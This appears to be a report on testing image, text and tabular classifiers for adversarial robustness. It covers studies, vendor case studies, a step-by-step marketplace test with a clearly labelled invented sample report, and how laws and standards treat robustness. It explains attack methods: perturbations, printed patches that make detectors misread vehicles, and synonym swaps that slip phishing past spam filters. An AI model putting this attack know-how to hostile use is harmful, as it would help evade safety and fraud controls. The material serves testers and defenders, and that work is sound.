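Ordinary errors are often excusable, for example because the picture is blurred or the pose is unusual. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary and adversarial errors on an artificial visual task where they knew the true boundary between the classes. With practically unlimited training data, ordinary errors lay near that boundary, on images that people also found difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes.

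When the attack was limited to images that could occur in the task, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. The rest were near the true boundary and resembled ordinary errors. An attack limited to realistic changes may therefore be more informative about ordinary failures than one that can alter every pixel separately. However, the task defined exactly which images could occur, and no such definition exists for real photographs.

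Adversarial training removes many obvious mistakes, which suggests that a robust model might divide images into classes roughly as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four of the most robust ImageNet networks. They used an image generator to search for pictures that one network confidently put in one class, such as "lion", and another network put in a different class, such as "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

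The networks agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. The networks' agreement with people stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten people gave the same answer.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so each person agreed with exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50%. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues confirmed that a network with human-like boundaries could still have scored around 86%, lowering the other three scores, but none of the four stood out.

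Seventeen other robust networks are a fairer comparison because the search had not used them. On average, they agreed with individual people on 67.3% of the pictures, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not reliably agree with people more often.

The pictures came from a search for disagreement, so these percentages are not error rates on ordinary photographs. The study included no ordinarily trained networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training moved the boundaries towards human judgement or away from it. Its results do show that robust accuracy is not evidence that a model's remaining errors will be ones a person would make or expect. A robustness test covers only small neighbourhoods around existing images and reveals little about where the boundaries run between those neighbourhoods.

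### When a separate corruption test is needed

An attack result can only partly replace a noise test. If two models have useful gradients and one has clearly larger ℓ2 distances to an error, that model will probably tolerate more Gaussian noise. But to learn how often either model fails at a given noise level, the tester has to add the noise and count the errors.

For blur, fog, compression or a new location, even the order is unreliable, so any model that will face these conditions needs to be tested under them. The standard corruptions are a starting point, but a road-sign system also needs tests with dirty lenses, low sun and the cameras it will use. The results need to cover each class and each condition separately, because an average over 15 kinds of damage can rise while accuracy in fog falls. They also need to include accuracy on unaltered images, to show how much of a weakness is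 due to the condition.

A corruption test is also useful to a tester who cares mainly about attackers. Ford and colleagues found that a defence which only makes gradients vanish does not improve accuracy under noise as successful adversarial training does. If robust accuracy rises sharply but tolerance of Gaussian noise does not, the tester should suspect that the attack was too weak before crediting the defence.

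## Running a test on a real system

Outside research, companies run adversarial tests for clients who have to decide whether and how to use a model. The UK government collects case studies of this work in its Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques. Advai, a British testing company, wrote three of them about its own work. These three describe the company's methods but give no figures, so they don't show how well the methods work.

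### Advai and CalypsoAI

OECD's *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* describes how Advai tests object detectors, which find and label objects in an image. Advai alters images in ways that could occur naturally, for example by adding camera noise, rotating them or changing the lighting. It also adds perturbations tuned to do the most damage. If a detector fails in fog, Advai may suggest training it on images with artificial fog.

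Advai claims that these tuned perturbations are also "a reliable method of assessing general robustness to natural vulnerabilities", because the tester can constrain the search. The claim is too broad, since weakness under attack is a poor predictor of failures in conditions such as fog. A search limited to realistic changes might predict them better, but Advai does not describe its constraints or compare its results with failures in use.

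Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* tested a system that confirms people's identity from their faces. The attacks used manipulated and fake images, and the test included the "liveness" check, which should confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Advai found biases related to beards, glasses and sex-based features, and recommended more varied training data. The assessment does not report which groups did worse, or by how much. A face-verification system gives only two answers, "same person" and "different person", so the tester has to split the results by trait as well as by class to expose such biases.

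Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* explains how the company uses a model's points of failure to set operating limits, beyond which the model is likely to fail. For example, a hypothetical detector might miss 2% of vehicles when the camera is level, 4% when it tilts by 10 degrees and 11% when it tilts by 20. If the client can accept a 5% miss rate, the limit is 10 degrees. Advai notes that choosing the acceptable rate requires someone in the client's organisation who knows its appetite for risk.

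A limit on tilt is practical because the client can measure tilt while the detector is running. Nobody can measure the size of an adversarial perturbation then, because the unaltered image is not available for comparison. If a model fails at a perturbation of 3/255, the client needs a different remedy, such as restricting who can submit images.

VentureBeat reported that the US Department of Homeland Security was using CalypsoAI's VESPR Validate to test baggage-screening models as part of Screening at Speed, a programme to make airport screening faster. CalypsoAI's chief executive, Neil Serebryany, said that the company can test a model with only a subset of the training data, using both adversarial attacks and real-world scenarios. He said that much of the difficulty is identifying the exact conditions in which the client will use the model. Nearly all of these details come from Serebryany,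 and VentureBeat reports no test results.

### A test procedure

Suppose that an online marketplace uses a classifier to sort sellers' photographs into six classes. The site bans firearms and e-cigarettes, and permits toys, drills, pens and flashlights. A tester could proceed in this order:

1. **Name the harmful errors.** Here, a harmful error occurs when a photograph of a banned item gets any permitted label. The site's managers decide how many such errors they can accept before they see any results.
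2. **Fix the threat model.** Sellers control every pixel they upload, so a limit on pixel changes is realistic. They learn only whether the site accepts a photograph, but the tester assumes white-box access to be cautious. The site shrinks and compresses each photograph, so the attack has to include both steps.
3. **Run a general test.** The tester attacks every class with several kinds of attack, including one that needs no gradients, and checks that the search worked. The tester also records accuracy on unaltered images.
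4. **Rank the classes.** The tester sorts them by robust accuracy and looks for traits that the weakest images share.
5. **Confirm the weakest classes on fresh images.** The lowest score in the first test may partly reflect bad luck.
6. **Run targeted tests on the harmful confusions.** The tester attacks images of both banned classes, even if one did well in the general test. Each image needs a separate attack towards every permitted class, including after one has succeeded.
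7. **Decide what to do.** The managers can retrain the model, restrict its use or have people check some of its answers. A retrained model needs a new test with new perturbations.

Free software covers most of the attacks. The Alan Turing Institute points testers to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), SecML-Torch for deep networks, and TextAttack for language models and text classifiers. Default settings need care, since ART's version of APGD was weak in the AttackBench comparison.

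### A sample report

The following one-page report shows how the marketplace's tester might present the results. All of its figures are invented.

**Robustness report: marketplace photograph classifier (invented figures)**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful error | A firearm or e-cigarette gets a permitted label |
| Limit, set before the test | 15% of each banned class, under attack |
| Threat model | White-box, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, with the site's resizing and compression included |
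| Attacks | AutoAttack for the general test, targeted APGD for the harmful errors |
| Check on the search | With no limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeded on all 100 sample images |

**General test, 500 images per class (invented figures)**

| Class | Correct, unaltered | Correct under attack | Correct under attack, 500 fresh images (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarette | 92% | 41% | 43% (39–47%) |
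| Pen | 93% | 46% | 48% (44–52%) |
| Flashlight | 94% | 56% | – |
| Toy | 96% | 58% | – |
| Drill | 98% | 77% | – |
| Firearm | 97% | 88% | – |
| All classes | 95% | 61% | – |

**Harmful errors, 500 fresh images per banned class (invented figures)**

| Source class | → Pen | → Flashlight | → Toy | → Drill | Any permitted label (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarette | 245 | 120 | 30 | 12 | 280, or 56% (52–60%) |
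| Firearm | 2 | 5 | 40 | 17 | 50, or 10% (7–13%) |

Without an attack, the system gave a permitted label to 7% of e-cigarettes and 2% of firearms in ordinary photographs. In dim photographs, the figures were 11% and 4%. All these figures are invented.

**Decision:** E-cigarettes exceed the limit. A person will check every listing labelled "pen" or "flashlight" until a retrained model passes the same test.

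The general test identifies two weak classes, but only one contains banned items. Mistaking a pen for an e-cigarette may annoy the seller, but it does not let a banned item go on sale.

The managers can also use the targeted results to estimate how well the human check will work. A seller who knows about it will avoid the labels "pen" and "flashlight" where possible. Suppose that 36 of the 500 e-cigarettes can still pass as a toy or a drill. These listings bypass the check, which leaves a harmful error rate of 7% even if the reviewers make no mistakes. The other 244 vulnerable e-cigarettes have to get past a reviewer. If reviewers miss 10% of them, about 24 more get through and the rate rises to 12%. Reviewers could miss about 16% of the 244 before the rate exceeds the 15% limit.

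An untargeted attack could not support this estimate, because it records only one wrong label for each photograph.

If pens and flashlights make up 6,000 listings a day and each check takes 20 seconds, the checks also take reviewers about 33 hours a day. Retraining might eventually save that work, but it could lower accuracy on ordinary photographs or weaken another class.

### Object detectors

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence value. It can mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that is not there. The table of source and target classes therefore needs an extra column for missed objects, which may be the most harmful errors.

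An attacker usually cannot edit the digital image from someone else's camera, but may be able to change the object in front of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which altered inputs made models misread stop signs as speed limits and misidentify people wearing glasses. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, from the UK government's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), describes printed patterns that Advai developed with UK defence funding. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, says such a pattern could make a drone's software read a van as a tree or miss a vehicle. DASA gives no success rates.

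A printed patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it covers only part of the scene, so its area is a better budget than the largest change to any one pixel. A patch that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image can change about 2,500 pixels.

The pattern also has to work at different distances and angles, so the tester can average the gradient over many simulated views, as in attacks on defences that use randomness. The tester still has to do a final test with the printed patch and the real camera, because printing changes the colours and the simulation may leave out effects such as glare.

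### Text classifiers

An attack on text has to replace, add or remove whole characters or words, so its budget is usually a number of edits.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding one word to turn "the refund arrived" into "the refund never arrived" may change the correct label, while replacing five words with close synonyms may not. For spam filters, the Turing Institute suggests substituted characters, synonyms and formatting tricks that keep a phishing email readable. The tester should have people read a sample of the altered messages to confirm that the original label still applies.

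The search can be large even for short messages. If each word in a 20-word message has ten synonyms, there are 200 ways to replace one word and about 1.55 billion ways to replace five. A common shortcut is to find the words that most affect the model's score and replace those first.

Some useful text tests do not search for the worst case. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft international standard on testing neural networks, gives three examples. The tester can swap neighbouring letters at random, or add a random web link to the end of a message, and check that the model's answer stays the same. For a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, the tester can add a positive phrase and check that the model's confidence in "positive" does not fall. These tests compare the model's outputs before and after a change, so the tester does not need correct labels.

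### Tabular data

A row in a table may contain an income in pounds, an age in years and a type of employment. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, an attack could change the income by one pound and the age by one year. Rescaling the columns makes the numbers comparable but does not make the changes realistic, because an applicant may be able to exaggerate an income but not alter the age on an identity document.

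The tester should therefore set a separate limit for each field. For a model that decides on loans, the limits might look like this invented example:

| Field | Where the value comes from | Change allowed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Identity document | None |
| Existing debt | Credit agency | None |
| Income | The applicant's own statement | Up to 10% higher |
| Years in current job | The applicant's own statement | Up to 2 years longer, if the applicant is old enough |

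With small tables of this kind, unlike with images, the tester can try every allowed combination. For an applicant with an income of £30,000, 31 incomes in steps of £100, each with three lengths of employment, make only 93 combinations. If the tester tries them all and none changes a refusal into an approval, the model is robust for that applicant within the stated limits and steps, and no stronger attack could overturn that result.

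Fields with a clear meaning also make it easier to state rules for all possible inputs. One rule might be that more existing debt must never turn a refusal into an approval. ISO/IEC (2023), the standard on formal methods for neural networks, explains how to check a rule mathematically. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

Robust training cannot solve every problem with false data. A model can learn to recognise a cat in a slightly altered photograph because the photograph still shows the cat. But a loan application with a false income doesn't contain the true one, so the lender has to verify the income. Otherwise, if an income of £33,000 would justify the loan, even a perfect model will approve an applicant who earns £30,000 and claims £33,000.

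### What laws and standards require

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Robustness results for each class |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required |
| IEEE 3129-2023, for image recognition | Active standard | Not mentioned in the public summary |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | Published technical report | Not required; gives background on methods |
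| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | Published standard | Not mentioned in the public summary |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft; voting closed by June 2026 | Optional |
| NIST AI 100-2e2025 | Final and voluntary; a draft of a new edition is open for comment | Not required |

Only the EU AI Act has the force of law. It has special rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include credit scoring, software that sorts job applications and safety components in transport. *Article 15*, also on the Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their instructions must state the accuracy and how the developer measured it. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum score.

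Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, and errors and faults from the system's surroundings in a separate paragraph. A developer therefore needs evidence about both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect the legal terms with those used in machine-learning research.

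The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026.

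Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A developer who follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one such standard. It covers quality management, so no robustness test yet gives a developer this presumption.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series gives more detail on testing. ISO/IEC (2021) is an overview of existing methods, and the 2023 standard covers mathematical proof. The draft third part, on statistical tests, requires developers to set and justify thresholds before they assess the system, and to test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones. After deployment, they must regularly collect new data and check the system against the same thresholds.

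The draft comes closest to requiring separate results for each class. It lets testers divide the data into regions if they can justify doing so, and requires them to compare the result for each part of the intended range of inputs with that part's own threshold. A developer could treat every class as a separate part, but the draft does not require this.

The draft's guidance on attacks is also loose. It suggests measuring the error rate at a fixed maximum perturbation and names FGSM and PGD as possible methods, but the choice between them can decide whether a system passes. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network would pass a threshold of 50% robust accuracy under FGSM but fail it under 20-step PGD.

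The IEEE (2023) standard for image recognition services covers both common corruptions and adversarial attacks. The IEEE (2024) standard for language services also covers both, and its corruptions include characters or words that someone has accidentally deleted, added or repeated.

NIST's taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary for an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, which is useful in the second step of the procedure. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because it depends on the application. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which can carry out tasks on their own. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

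A buyer who wants results for each class should ask for them in the contract, along with the number of images per class and the attacks used.
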